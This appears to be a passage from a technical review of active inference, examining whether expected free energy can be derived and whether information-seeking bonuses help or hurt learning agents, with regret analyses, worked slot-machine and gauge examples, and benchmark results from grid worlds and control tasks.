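Like Kuhn's agent with limited deliberation, the FEEF agent is indifferent between the gauges because its objective rewards noise as much as information. Millidge and colleagues notice the additional term that attracts the agent to uncertain observations but describe it as a further incentive to explore.

The FEEF is further from expected utility than the FEF is, because it still contains the entropy of the predicted observations. An agent that minimises the FEEF would choose, from the three lamps described earlier, the one that flickers at random over the one that is always green, which even an agent that minimises G would not do.

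### Starting from physics

Friston and others also justify expected free energy without extending F into the future. A creature that survives keeps returning to a limited range of conditions, so over a long period its states, observations and actions follow a stable distribution, called a steady state. Friston's 2019 monograph *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* uses this distribution in place of chosen preferences, so the outcomes that a creature of a given kind typically experiences count as the ones it prefers.

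The link to G is a piece of algebra. Let P(s,o,a) be the steady-state probability of a state, an observation and an action, and let P(s,o) serve as the preference distribution. Then

G(a) = −ln P(a) + E[−ln P(o|s,a)] − E[−ln P(a|s,o)].

The middle term is the uncertainty about the observation given the state and action, and the last term is the uncertainty about the action given the state and observation. If both are zero, G(a) = −ln P(a), so the agent most often takes the actions with the lowest G.

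*Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (Barp, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) restricts the argument to "precise agents", which respond to their surroundings without adding noise of their own. Related derivations use path integrals, which assign probabilities to whole histories of the agent and its environment instead of to momentary states.

The result can fail without the assumption of precision. Suppose an agent reads the good gauge and the broken one equally often out of habit, and the boiler is safe half the time whichever gauge it reads. Then −ln P(a) is 0.693 for both gauges, but G, with the resulting steady state as its preference distribution, is 0.441 for the good gauge and 0.780 for the broken one. G does not match the agent's behaviour because the readings are noisy. If the state of the world fixed every observation, the result would hold,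 but ambiguity would be zero and no gauge would be more reliable than another.

Even where the algebra works, it describes what an agent at its steady state already does. It does not determine which plan an agent should choose in new circumstances, or when a modeller has given it a goal that it has never achieved. Millidge and colleagues add that the argument derives G from a more general free energy that itself needs a justification.

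Other critics question whether the physics supports talk of inference at all. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) gives counterexamples to the original mathematical result connecting a system's motion to Bayesian inference. *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) studies simple linear systems with random noise and finds that the conditions the theory needs hold only within a narrow range of parameters. Those conditions rule out asymmetries between perception and action that living things normally have.

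### Adding priors to the model

A group at Eindhoven University of Technology has taken the opposite approach. It keeps ordinary variational free energy as the objective and changes the model until G comes out. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues published the theorem in April 2025, in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, before they had run any simulations. They multiply the agent's model by its preferences over states and by three further factors, the epistemic priors:

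| Factor on | Value | Part of G that it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | exp(entropy of the predicted states) | Entropy term in risk |
| States | exp(−entropy of the observation in that state) | Ambiguity |
| States and observations | exp(information the observation gives about unknown parameters) | Novelty |

The free energy of the enlarged model is then

F = average G of the plans + complexity + a constant,

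where complexity is the KL divergence from the agent's beliefs about the future to the predictions of its original model. When F is at its minimum, the agent gives each plan a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−G − complexity).

The motivation is partly philosophical. If all thought and action come from minimising variational free energy, it is awkward for an agent to choose its plans with a separate, hand-written search. The motivation is also practical, because a program can minimise free energy by passing messages between the parts of its model, and can stop at any time with a usable answer.

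The proof works because free energy includes −ln of every factor in the agent's model, so multiplying the model by exp(−c) adds c to the free energy, for any c. For example, multiplying the probability of every plan that begins with a left turn by e would lower the free energy of those plans by one nat. Millidge and colleagues mention empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its future, as another objective that an agent could use if nothing compels it to use G. A suitable factor would make empowerment "follow" from variational inference as well.

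The theorem therefore shows that an agent can minimise G by variational inference, but not that an agent doing variational inference must minimise G, because someone has to add the epistemic priors first. The only reason given for the particular form of these priors is that they produce G.

### Priors that depend on the answer

The epistemic priors are also unusual because they contain the entropies of distributions that the agent has yet to infer, whereas a prior normally represents what the agent believes before inference. Waldeck (2026), who builds on the theorem in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, writes that G "is not a VFE against any fixed model". F is an upper bound on the surprise, which is fixed when the model is fixed but changes if the model changes with the agent's beliefs.

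According to the 2025 paper, normalising the priors so that their probabilities sum to 1 does not affect the result. But the normaliser is a sum of exp(entropy) over the plans, which is constant only if the agent holds its predicted states fixed.

Suppose the agent in the boiler example is free to choose whatever beliefs minimise F, the boiler is equally likely to be safe or overheating, and the agent prefers a safe boiler by 0.8 to 0.2. Its belief then minimises the sum of the risk and the divergence from the true 50-50 probabilities. As a result, the agent believes the boiler is 67% likely to be safe, which is too optimistic, because it wants the boiler to be safe.

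The agent's beliefs about the gauge are distorted in a similar way. Ambiguity and complexity add up to the average of −ln P(o|s), which is lowest when the agent is certain that it will get the most likely reading. The agent therefore plans as though the good gauge were never wrong, although it is wrong 10% of the time. It chooses that gauge over the broken one 64% of the time, compared with 59% for an agent that minimises G using accurate predictions.

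De Vries and colleagues interpret the complexity term as reflecting limits on computing resources. In this example complexity is positive even without such limits, because the agent gives up some accuracy to score better on its preferences. A modeller can avoid this distortion by fixing the predictions to those of the original model. Complexity is then zero and the theorem gives G exactly, but the agent has only the plan left to infer, and it does that by calculating G.

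Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, identify a related technical problem in which an entropy term from the priors makes the objective degenerate when it is split into the local pieces that message passing needs. They add an auxiliary variable to fix this. They also notice that the contribution of the prior on states cancels completely against part of the prior on states and observations, and they call for revising both.

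### Two versions of G, one theorem

The 2025 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* defines the prior on states using the overall uncertainty about the observation, including any that comes from not knowing the model's parameters. The version published in 2026 uses only the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known. It also changes the definition of ambiguity in G in the same way, so the theorem holds in both versions.

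The change affects what the agent does. As far as the agent knows, the untested gauge could have any degree of reliability. The total uncertainty about its reading is 0.693 nats. Of this, 0.193 comes from not knowing how reliable the gauge is, and 0.500 would remain if the agent knew. The agent again prefers a safe boiler by 0.8 to 0.2, so the risk is 0.223 for either gauge.

| Nats | Good gauge | Untested gauge | Choice |
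|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: 0.223 + overall uncertainty − novelty | 0.548 | 0.723 | Good gauge |
| 2026: 0.223 + remaining uncertainty − novelty | 0.548 | 0.530 | Untested gauge |

In the 2026 version, learning about the gauge counts twice, once as reduced ambiguity and once as novelty. Waldeck's formula has the same factor of two, but Waldeck argues that this is not double counting, because each prior contributes one unit for a separate reason. The theorem gives no grounds for choosing between the two versions, since the priors were tailored to each definition of G and could be tailored equally well to a third. This is good evidence that the priors build G in rather than explain it.

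### What the priors do in simulations

The experiments in the 2026 version show that the priors make an agent look for information. In a T-maze, agents with the priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Two types of agent without the priors never visited the cue, and they found the reward 48% and 52% of the time, as expected from guessing.

In the grid world with a key and a locked door, a planner that used free energy with only preferences succeeded in 4% of episodes. Adding either the epistemic priors or a different correction that contains no reward for information raised the success rate to the 89% mentioned earlier.

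In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) explain that other correction, the "planning correction" from *What type of inference is planning?*. Minimising free energy normally favours varied beliefs, including an agent's beliefs about its own actions. It also lets the agent assume that chance events will go its way, a fault known as optimistic inference. The planning correction adds the entropy of the agent's actions back as a penalty, so that the minimisation finds the best policy. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that an agent needs both this correction and the epistemic priors to plan properly.

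They prove that the epistemic priors are equivalent to adding certain entropies to the free energy, and arrange the resulting objectives in a series:

| Added to free energy with preferences | Resulting objective |
|---|---|
| Nothing | KL control |
| Entropy of actions, given the state | Expected reward |
| The above, minus the entropy of the next state | Risk |
| The above, plus the terms for ambiguity and novelty | Expected free energy |

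All four planners do variational inference, and one of them maximises expected reward. Nuijten and colleagues write that the commitment specific to active inference "lives entirely in the last" of three modelling choices, the choice of entropy correction. This is a weaker claim than that variational inference leads to G.

The second row needs a qualification. The planner maximises expected reward if its predictions have to match its model of the world. If the predictions are free to vary, as in the general theorem, it maximises the expected value of exp(total reward). Such an agent prefers a coin toss that yields a reward of 1 or 0 to a certain reward of 0.55, because the expected value of exp(reward) is 1.86 for the toss and 1.73 for the certain reward. Both objectives are expected utilities, but they imply different attitudes to risk.

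Nuijten and colleagues compared the planners on three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes each:

- In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes. It can switch on a scanner that makes all its later observations nearly perfect.
- In RockSample, it can check whether each of three rocks is good, collect rocks, or leave for a fixed reward. Each check gives one noisy reading.
- In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hidden dangers. A scan sharpens its senses for a single step.

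| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52% | 1.00 | 1% |
| Expected reward | 55% | 1.00 | 6% |
| Risk | 50% | 1.00 | 24% |
| Earlier method with epistemic priors, without novelty | 96% | 1.00 | 5% |
| Full expected free energy | 96% | 4.01 | 41% |

The earlier method recomputes the priors between rounds of inference and omits the novelty prior. It learns to use the scanner in Frozen Lake, where scanning permanently reduces ambiguity. In the other two worlds, a check or scan affects only one observation and is useful for what that observation reveals about the layout or the rocks. Only the full method accounts for this benefit. In RockSample, it collected 98.7% of the good rocks, while every other planner walked straight to the exit.

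Nuijten and colleagues write that without the novelty term a check has no value, so leaving is the best option. This is true of their planners, whose policies depend on the agent's state but not on the check's result. Suppose a good rock gives a reward of 1, a bad one gives −2, and half of them are good. Collecting an unchecked rock then yields −0.5 on average, while using a perfect check and collecting the rock only if it is good yields 0.5. A reward maximiser that could represent this second plan would check the rock. In the first T-maze, too, a reward for information made up for a plan missing from the list.

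### Curiosity that depends on the approximation

Waldeck's work shows how easily the reward for information can disappear. An agent that has to learn how its sensors and movements work usually treats its beliefs about them as independent of its beliefs about states, because this makes the updates simple. But then an imagined observation cannot change what the agent believes about its sensors, so the novelty of every observation is zero and the agent has no reason to test anything.

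To restore the novelty, Waldeck gives each future time step its own copy of the unknown parameters and stops observations imagined at one step from affecting the copies at other steps. The resulting planner reached the goal in every episode on two grid worlds where an agent must explore to find the safe route. The other message-passing planners either stopped learning too early or took a risky route.

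Waldeck acknowledges that, because the copies are separate, the novelty of an observation does not fall when the agent plans to repeat it. Two readings of the untested gauge in the same context count for 0.386 nats, although together they would provide only 0.330. The agent partly corrects this by replanning after each real observation.

So two agents with the same model and the same preferences, both minimising a free energy, can differ completely in how curious they are, depending on which approximation the modeller chose. In the simplest case, with exact inference and preferred readings as the target, the FEF has no reward for information. This suggests that curiosity isn't a consequence of inference itself, because if it were, we would expect better approximations to bring it out more clearly.

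### What would a derivation settle?

The origin of G does not affect whether it is an expected utility, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns only how an agent ranks its options. An agent that minimises G prefers the 75/25 gamble to its best outcome whether G comes from physics, variational inference or a modeller's intuition.

The dispute matters for the claim that active inference is the more fundamental theory. If the free energy principle required every agent to minimise G, a pure expected utility maximiser could exist only as a limiting case. The FEF removes this requirement because it extends free energy to future observations at least as faithfully as G does. An agent that minimises the FEF with the standard preferences maximises expected utility at any preference strength. Millidge and colleagues leave open which objective, if any, the principle requires, and do not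 object to using G where it works well.

A successful derivation might also seem to fix how much information is worth. One can write a whole family of objectives as

FEF − w × (information gain),

where w = 0 gives expected utility and w = 1 gives G, again with the standard preferences. If the broken gauge reads "safe" more and more often, an agent with w = 0 switches to it as soon as it passes 50%, one with w = 0.5 at 63% and one with w = 1 at 77%. Proponents could say that only w = 1 has a principled basis.

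But the agent's ranking of plans depends only on the ratio of w to the preference strength β. An agent with w = 1 and β = 2 ranks all plans exactly as one with w = 0.5 and β = 1 does. So even a proof that w must be 1 would not determine how much utility an agent should give up for a nat of information, unless β were fixed on other grounds.

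## Does seeking information help or hurt an agent that must learn?

A bonus for information could still be justified, however it is derived, if it helps an agent collect more reward. Wei's bounds concern agents that already know how their environment works. An agent that has to learn this finds out about an action mainly by taking it, so it can give up on the best action after a run of bad luck and never discover the mistake.

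The usual measure of success is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with an optimal agent that knows the environment. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the agent keeps losing reward at the same rate. If it grows as the square root of the number of rounds, 100 times as many rounds bring 10 times the regret, so the average loss per round falls to a tenth.

### Exploring by confidence bounds

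Suppose an agent can either play a slot machine, which pays 1 with a probability the agent doesn't know, or take a sure 0.45. The machine pays half the time, so the agent should play it. An agent that goes by its average winnings from the machine may lose a few times, switch to the sure payment and stay there, because that average doesn't change unless the agent plays.

The standard remedy is optimism, which means adding a confidence width to each average and taking the action with the highest sum. The width is large enough that the sum is very unlikely to fall below the true value. For example, after N plays there is at most a 1% chance that the average is more than √(ln 100 / (2N)) too low. This width is 1.07 after 2 plays and 0.15 after 100. It protects against underestimates, which the agent would otherwise never correct. Overestimates don't need this protection, because the agent takes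 the overrated action and sees the results.

For decisions with several steps, the UCBVI algorithm adds such a width at every step as it works backwards from the end. A variant, Bayes-UCBVI, starts from a posterior distribution over the environment and uses a high quantile of the value that follows each action. The regret of both grows roughly as √T, where T is the total number of steps.

### A bonus that fades too fast

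*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares these algorithms with active inference. Its agents see the state, or perhaps only which group of similar states it belongs to, and must learn where each action leads. The relevant information is therefore novelty, which here means the information an outcome gives about the probabilities of an action's outcomes. The agent adds λ times the novelty to its estimate of reward. In standard active inference, λ is 1/β, the amount of reward that one nat of information is worth.

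For a machine that wins about half the time, the error and the novelty shrink at different rates:

| Plays so far (N) | Typical error in the average, 0.5/√N | Novelty of one more play, about 1/(2N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

After 10 plays the error is about 3 times the novelty, and after 10,000 plays it is 100 times the novelty, so no fixed λ can keep the bonus as large as the error.

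Suppose the agent starts with a count of 1 for a win and 1 for a loss, and λ is 1. It values the machine at 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.69 and plays. After one loss the value is 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47, still above the sure payment of 0.45, so it plays again. After a second loss the value is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, so it takes the sure payment. Neither number can change unless the agent plays, so it never plays again. This happens a quarter of the time and costs the agent 0.05 in every later round. Kandemir and Çelikok call this locking out.

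They prove that lock-out can happen at any fixed λ. In their example, a risky action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a safe action gives slightly less than 0.5. With λ = 1, their simplest prior and a safe reward of 0.497, the agent has at least a 1/24 chance of taking the risky action no more than 800 times, however many rounds it plays. A larger λ postpones the lock-out, but the agent then locks out just as often on another problem, where the difference between the actions is smaller. To get regret of order √K over K rounds, λ has to grow at least as fast as √K, unless the prior is made more optimistic as K grows.

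The preference strength β has to shrink as 1/√K when the agent must learn its environment. When the agent already knows its environment, Da Costa and colleagues instead need β to grow without limit for active inference to maximise reward.

### Is lock-out irrational?

A Bayes-optimal agent can lock out too. If it has the same starting counts and values each round's reward at 90% of the previous round's, it plays the machine, plays again after one loss, and gives up for good after two, as the agent with the novelty bonus does. Because it discounts later rewards this much, after two losses it expects to do worse by playing on than by stopping.

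Regret is measured against an agent that already knows the environment, with every round weighted equally, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent accepts that it will sometimes be wrong. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a 2009 result by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng that shows the difference. A bonus that shrinks as 1/N can bring an agent close to Bayes-optimal performance, but any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√N will fail on some problem when the agent is compared with one that knows the environment. Lock-out therefore counts against the novelty bonus as a way to keep regret low, but does not show that the agent falls short of maximising expected utility.

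### Other sources of linear regret

The lock-out theorem concerns an agent that knows the rewards, always takes the action it values most, and has novelty as its only bonus. Kandemir and Çelikok prove two further results showing that agents closer to standard active inference also have regret proportional to the number of rounds.

One problem affects agents that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on β. If β is fixed, every action keeps some minimum probability, however much the agent has learned. At β = 10, an agent that knew the machine was worth 0.50 would still take the guaranteed 0.45 in 38% of rounds. Control as inference has the same problem. Raising β over time solves it but also removes the bonus for information.

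The other concerns the entropy reward that made an earlier agent, which could see its state, choose a gamble over its best outcome. This reward doesn't fall with experience if the environment is random. Suppose one path yields 1 at every step, and another leads at random to one of ten states that each yield 1 − Δ. Even an agent that knows all this prefers the random path whenever βΔ is less than ln 10, or 2.30 nats. At β = 10, it will give up as much as 0.23 per step.

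In the slot-machine example, this reward for entropy would prevent the lock-out, because only the machine's payout is unpredictable. But it would also keep the agent playing a machine that paid only 40% of the time. Kandemir and Çelikok acknowledge that their lock-out proof doesn't cover a greedy agent with both bonuses.

### Taking the square root

An agent can still derive a valid confidence width from information. If two distributions are D nats apart in KL divergence, their averages of any quantity differ by at most the range of that quantity times √(D/2). Novelty is the average KL divergence from the distributions the agent considers possible to its current prediction, so it limits how wrong the agent's estimate is likely to be. The limit is proportional to the square root of novelty rather than novelty itself.

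Kandemir and Çelikok use this to build "calibrated" active inference. The main part of its bonus is

2 × (range of future value) × √(ℓ × novelty),

where ℓ is a confidence factor that grows logarithmically. The agent takes its highest-valued action and gets no reward for the entropy of predicted states. In the slot-machine example, with ℓ = 1, the bonus after two losses is 0.64. The agent values the machine at 0.89 and keeps playing.

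The square root makes the bonus shrink as 1/√N, at the same rate as the error. Equivalently, the reward that the agent will give up for a nat of information rises as √N instead of staying at 1/β. The confidence factor is also needed, because with a fixed weight the agent can still get locked out of an option, though in the example this takes 64 bad results in a row. Powers below one half make the agent explore for too long.

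Calibrated active inference has regret of order √T if the grouping of states loses nothing that matters, which is no better than methods that use confidence bounds. For a fixed reward, its regret bound is √Γ times that of Bayes-UCBVI, where Γ is the largest number of different states that one action can lead to. If Γ is 100, the bound is 10 times as large. The bound is larger because novelty measures uncertainty about the whole distribution of next states, while the agent needs only their average value. Novelty also depends almost entirely on how often the agent has taken the action and how many different outcomes it has seen, so a bonus calculated from those counts would work about as well.

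### Goals chosen after the data

Uncertainty about the whole distribution becomes useful when the reward changes in response to what the agent has seen. For example, a wheel might have 1,000 equally likely slots. Before each round, someone tells the agent which slots pay 1 and offers a sure payment instead. For the first 4,000 spins, every slot pays. Each slot comes up 4 times on average, but some come up more often than others.

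Someone who has seen the record then announces that only the slots that came up fewer than 4 times will pay from now on. These are about 43% of the slots, so a spin is worth 0.43, but they account for only 24% of the recorded spins. For a set of slots chosen in advance, the recorded share would be off by more than 0.04 only one time in a million. An agent that adds a width of 0.04 to the recorded share therefore values a spin at 0.28. If it is offered a sure 0.35 instead, it accepts and never spins again.

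The width would have been right for almost any set of slots chosen beforehand. It fails here because the set was chosen to match the agent's errors, much like testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that Bayes-UCBVI can lock out in this way, with regret that grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

Novelty does not depend on which slots pay, so its square root covers every possible set at once. In the wheel example, with a uniform prior, the square root of the novelty is at least 0.26, and the agent multiplies it by at least 6. That is more than enough to cover the error. These are the orders of regret over K rounds in the worst case, ignoring most logarithmic factors:

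| Agent | Fixed reward | Goals chosen from the agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus with fixed λ | K | K |
| Bayes-UCBVI | √K | K/ln K |
| Calibrated active inference | √K | √K |

(The last entry requires the uniform prior.)

An agent may set its own goals from its data, as an animal does when its bodily set points adapt to its history. The rule that makes Bayes-UCBVI fail uses only the agent's own record, so the failure could occur without an opponent who studies the agent's sampling errors, and few people face such an opponent. Goals that change from round to round do not cause this failure if they were fixed before the start. Older algorithms with confidence sets for the whole distribution share this advantage with agents that seek information.

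This protection can increase regret. Kandemir and Çelikok show that, on a family of two-step problems with S states where the opponent also chooses the starting points, goals chosen from the data multiply any agent's regret by about S^¼ compared with a fixed goal. For agents that do not learn from past goals, the factor is about √S. With 10,000 states, these factors are about 10 and 100.

Past goals are informative because whoever picks the slots that pay knows the wheel. If only rarely seen slots pay, and the alternative is set just below the true value of a spin, the offer is evidence about the wheel. An active inference agent cannot use this evidence because it treats a goal as a preference rather than an observation. The larger factor therefore applies to calibrated active inference.

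### Curiosity about irrelevant observations

So far the agent has sought information about where its actions lead, which is relevant to reward. It may also have to learn which observations each state produces. Kandemir and Çelikok describe a problem in which the worse of two actions leads to many different observations that have no effect on reward. Their agent already knows the rewards, what its actions do, and which state each observation belongs to. It takes the worse action anyway, to learn how often each observation occurs.

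The result requires β to be below 0.09/Δ, where Δ is the difference in reward between the actions. With Δ = 0.1 and about 2,000 possible observations, the agent loses at least 50 units of reward on average over 1,000 rounds. The loss is proportional to the number of rounds as long as there are at least twice as many possible observations as rounds, though the agent's curiosity may fade once it has seen enough of the observations. Unlike the agent that prefers a random path, this one is learning something. Calibrated active inference avoids the loss because its bonus rewards only learning where actions lead.

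### When is curiosity sufficient?

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. Their agent repeatedly chooses a query, such as where to place a sensor, and sees an outcome. It picks the query with the highest value of

λ × (information gain) − (expected cost),

where the cost is the agent's estimate of how far the outcome falls short of the best one. A query teaches the agent something but does not change the situation it faces next.

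The main assumption, "sufficient curiosity", is that in every round λ is at least as large as the smallest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available queries. Then at least one query scores zero or more, so the chosen query must too. Its expected cost is therefore at most λ times its expected information gain. The total information available is limited, so the total cost is limited too.

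Their first theorem is about learning which of several hypotheses is true. If H₀ is the entropy of the agent's prior, then

λ_max × H₀/(Aε)

queries are enough to bring the expected probability of the wrong hypotheses down to ε, where λ_max is the largest λ used. With six equally likely hypotheses, λ = 2, A = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, that is about 143 queries.

A measures how much more cost the wrong hypotheses predict, on average, than the true one. The theorem needs A to be positive at every query the agent makes. This is a strong condition, and it can't hold for every hypothesis that might be true, because the hypotheses can't all predict less cost than average. If the wrong hypotheses predict less cost on average than the true one, the theorem gives no guarantee. The proof also assumes that the agent's entropy falls as fast as the agent expects. This is correct on average over the agent's prior,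 but it may not hold when a particular hypothesis is true. Correcting for this can multiply the number of queries by up to 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. In the example, 1/p is 6.

The second theorem limits regret when the unknown function is smooth, so that a query at one point is informative about nearby points. If ρ is the most information that T queries can provide, regret is at most

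λ_max × ρ + (a term of order √(Tρ)) + (the total error in the agent's estimate of cost),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. The last term matters because cost is measured from the best achievable outcome. The agent must know roughly how good that is, or learn it quickly. In Li and colleagues' test on a one-dimensional function, they calculated it from the true function and gave it to the agent. An agent with this knowledge is much less likely to settle for a poor option.

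### Do the two papers conflict?

The theorems are compatible because Kandemir and Çelikok fix λ and then look for a problem on which it fails, while Li and colleagues assume that λ is large enough for the problem in every round. If playing the slot machine is measured by its shortfall from a win, the expected shortfall after two losses is 0.75 and the novelty is 0.104. Sufficient curiosity then requires λ to be at least 7.2, whereas the agent that locked out had a λ of 1.

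But the condition is demanding, as the same example shows. As the agent learns that the machine pays half the time, the expected cost settles at 0.5 while the novelty falls to 1/(2N). To meet the condition, λ must therefore be at least N, so the bonus never falls below 0.5. If the machine paid only 40% of the time, the condition would hold the bonus at 0.6 or more, and the agent would keep playing a machine it knew was worse than the sure payment.

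The same difficulty arises under the second theorem, which concerns smooth functions and so does not cover the slot machine. In the test on a one-dimensional function, noise puts the average outcome about 0.04 away from the best value even at the best point. Every query therefore has an expected shortfall of at least 0.04, which sufficient curiosity requires information to offset. Over T queries, λ_max × ρ must be at least 0.04T. The bound is still true, but it grows in proportion to T and so cannot show that the agent stops losing reward.

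Li and colleagues say that their guarantees may be conservative. In their experiments with fixed weights, regret could fail to level off when curiosity was too low, but once curiosity was sufficient, adding more increased regret. They advise starting with a large λ and lowering it as the agent grows more confident. This makes sense once the agent has learned what it needs, but it conflicts with their own condition, which usually requires a larger λ as less information remains to be gained.

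### Who sets the exchange rate?

In *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026), Li, Parashar and colleagues describe λ as an exchange rate between knowledge and goals and treat it as a design choice. They tested it on three simulated monitoring tasks where an agent chooses where to take measurements before someone acts on the results. The best fixed λ was 0.1 for locating the source of a chemical plume, 0 for sending a response team when mistakes are more serious in some areas than in others, and 5 for choosing which of several suspected sources to repair.

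In these tasks, the agent's other term was the expected improvement in the final decision, which decision theorists call the value of information. With λ = 0, the agent therefore maximises expected utility looking one measurement ahead, and no alternative did better in the second task. The third task required many weak measurements before the decision could change. An agent that looks only one measurement ahead undervalues such measurements, and the bonus compensated for this.

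Li and colleagues also present GP-UCB, a popular confidence-bound method, as a form of active inference. They acknowledge in a footnote that the match is only approximate, because GP-UCB uses a standard deviation where their formula uses a variance, the square of the standard deviation. Kandemir and Çelikok identify this mismatch as the one that causes lock-out.

Active inference itself does not determine whether λ, the weight on the information bonus, should be 0, 0.1 or 5, or should grow as √N. A Bayes-optimal planner has no such weight to set, though it needs a prior and far more computation. Where the bonus did help the agent earn reward, someone had chosen its weight based on reward, using the range of future value in calibrated active inference and the results on each task in the monitoring experiments.

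## What happens when simulated agents and people are tested?

The regret theorems concern worst cases, so they do not show how much a reward for information helps or hurts on an ordinary task. Researchers have tried to measure this with simulated agents and human volunteers. In many of these tests, the agents differ in several ways at once. The one that values information may also plan further ahead or learn a better model of its surroundings. The most useful experiments change only the information term.

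### Goals that are out of sight

*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind on the mountain-car problem, with a reward only at the goal. The agent sees its state and uses neural networks to learn how its actions change that state. It minimises the FEEF, the proposed replacement for G. Minimising the FEEF here rewards the agent for gaining information about the learned model. A reward-only version has the same model and planner but no reward for information.

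The FEEF agent reached the best possible performance within a single episode. On average, the reward-only agent explored too little to perform well within 25 episodes, staying in the region that random actions can reach. On another task, Cup Catch, random actions are enough to find the reward, and all the agents needed about 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues' agent also outperformed soft actor-critic, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, at making a simulated cheetah run and flip. But soft actor-critic learns without a model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

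*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, November 2026) makes a fuller comparison, using expected free energy itself. The agent starts with untrained networks and no data. It receives noisy readings of positions and speeds, from which it has to learn a hidden state and how that state changes. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights in the last layer of its networks, which gives an exact formula for the information gain about those weights. At every step it plans the next 40 steps.

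The agent faced four tasks: swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright, the mountain car, swinging the tip of a two-jointed arm (the acrobot) above a line, and swinging a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. The researchers compared it with the same agent without the information term and with PETS, an established method that trains several networks and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward. They also tested a version of PETS that adds a bonus for actions whose predicted results differ between the networks, and they tuned the weight of that bonus for each task. The table shows the share of time each agent spent at the goal in its tenth episode, averaged over ten runs.

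| Task | Full agent | Without information term | PETS | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 5% |

Without the information term, the agent did worse than random actions on three of the four tasks. The reward is the same everywhere except near the goal. When the goal is more than 40 steps away, every plan the agent can simulate has the same predicted reward, so it cannot rank them and stays near its starting point. The full agent heads for unfamiliar states, where it gains more information. After one episode with the pendulum, the median information gain was 0.105 nats in states it had not visited and 0.038 nats in states it had. By the tenth episode with the acrobot, the full agent had covered 17% of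 the states, while the agent without the information term had covered 0.2%.

On the cart-pole, random pushes swing the pole through the upright position in half of all episodes, so both versions of the agent find the goal without looking for it and do equally well. The full agent's advantage also disappeared when Nuijten and de Vries used a reward that rises steadily towards the goal. The agent without the information term then succeeded in all ten runs on both the pendulum and the cart-pole, while the full agent succeeded in all ten on the pendulum and nine on the cart-pole.

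The mountain-car figures are hard to interpret. The episode continues after the car reaches the goal, and a car that passes the hilltop rolls to the edge of the track and stays there, still inside the goal region, which is why a random driver does so well. Nuijten and de Vries had planned to count successes, but after the runs they switched to measuring time spent at the goal, because random actions met their success criterion for the acrobot in most episodes. The choice of measure affects the comparison with the tuned bonus. The full agent's lead in time spent at the goal is significant on the acrobot but not on the mountain car, while its lead in successes is significant only on the mountain car. The agent without the information term fails on both tasks by either measure.

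This reward-only agent is a fairer comparison than the one in the T-maze because it looks 40 steps ahead, its planned actions can respond to the states it reaches, and it holds beliefs about the hidden state and about its own model. However, it treats its beliefs about the model as fixed when planning, so it cannot foresee that trying something new would make the goal reachable. The reward for information again makes up for what the planner overlooks, which is useful in practice because exact Bayes-optimal planning is infeasible for problems of this size.

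Other tests measure what the agent learns. Tschantz and colleagues placed an agent in a maze with no reward, and it explored more of the maze than an agent that moved at random. In their 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues removed information terms one by one from an agent that had to discover a rule. When they kept only the information gain about states, two hypotheses were still equally plausible after 32 trials. Information gain about parameters was enough to rule out many implausible hypotheses, and information gain about the hypotheses themselves mattered later, when only a few were left. These results show that the terms help an agent gather information, but they cannot show that the terms help it gain reward, because the tests measure success by the information gained.

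### Why one weight was enough

Nuijten and de Vries used the same preferences for all four tasks, with the goal about 7 nats better than anywhere else. They acknowledge that this scale acts as an exploration weight. To see how much it matters, they multiplied the information term by different factors on three of the tasks. Multiplying that term by 10 is equivalent to dividing the preference strength β by 10.

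With factors of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, the agent succeeded in every run. With a factor of 10, it succeeded in four of six runs on the pendulum and two of six on the cart-pole, because it sometimes kept exploring instead of holding the goal. PETS was more sensitive, although the two methods also differ in other ways. The bonus weights that suited PETS on the pendulum and the mountain car made it fail in every run on the cart-pole.

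The sparse reward helps to explain why such a wide range of β worked for the agent. While the goal is out of sight, all plans have the same expected reward, so the information terms determine the choice at any finite β. Once the agent can reach the goal, each step spent there is worth about 7 nats, while the information terms contribute only about 0.03 nats per step by the tenth episode. Reward and information therefore rarely compete, and their relative weight makes little difference. It would matter more in a task where every exploratory step reduced the reward.

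Nuijten and de Vries expect the right balance between information gain and preference to shift in larger problems, because only information gain grows with the number of dimensions in the model. Their planner also scores the information from each step separately, so it overvalues staying in one unfamiliar region.

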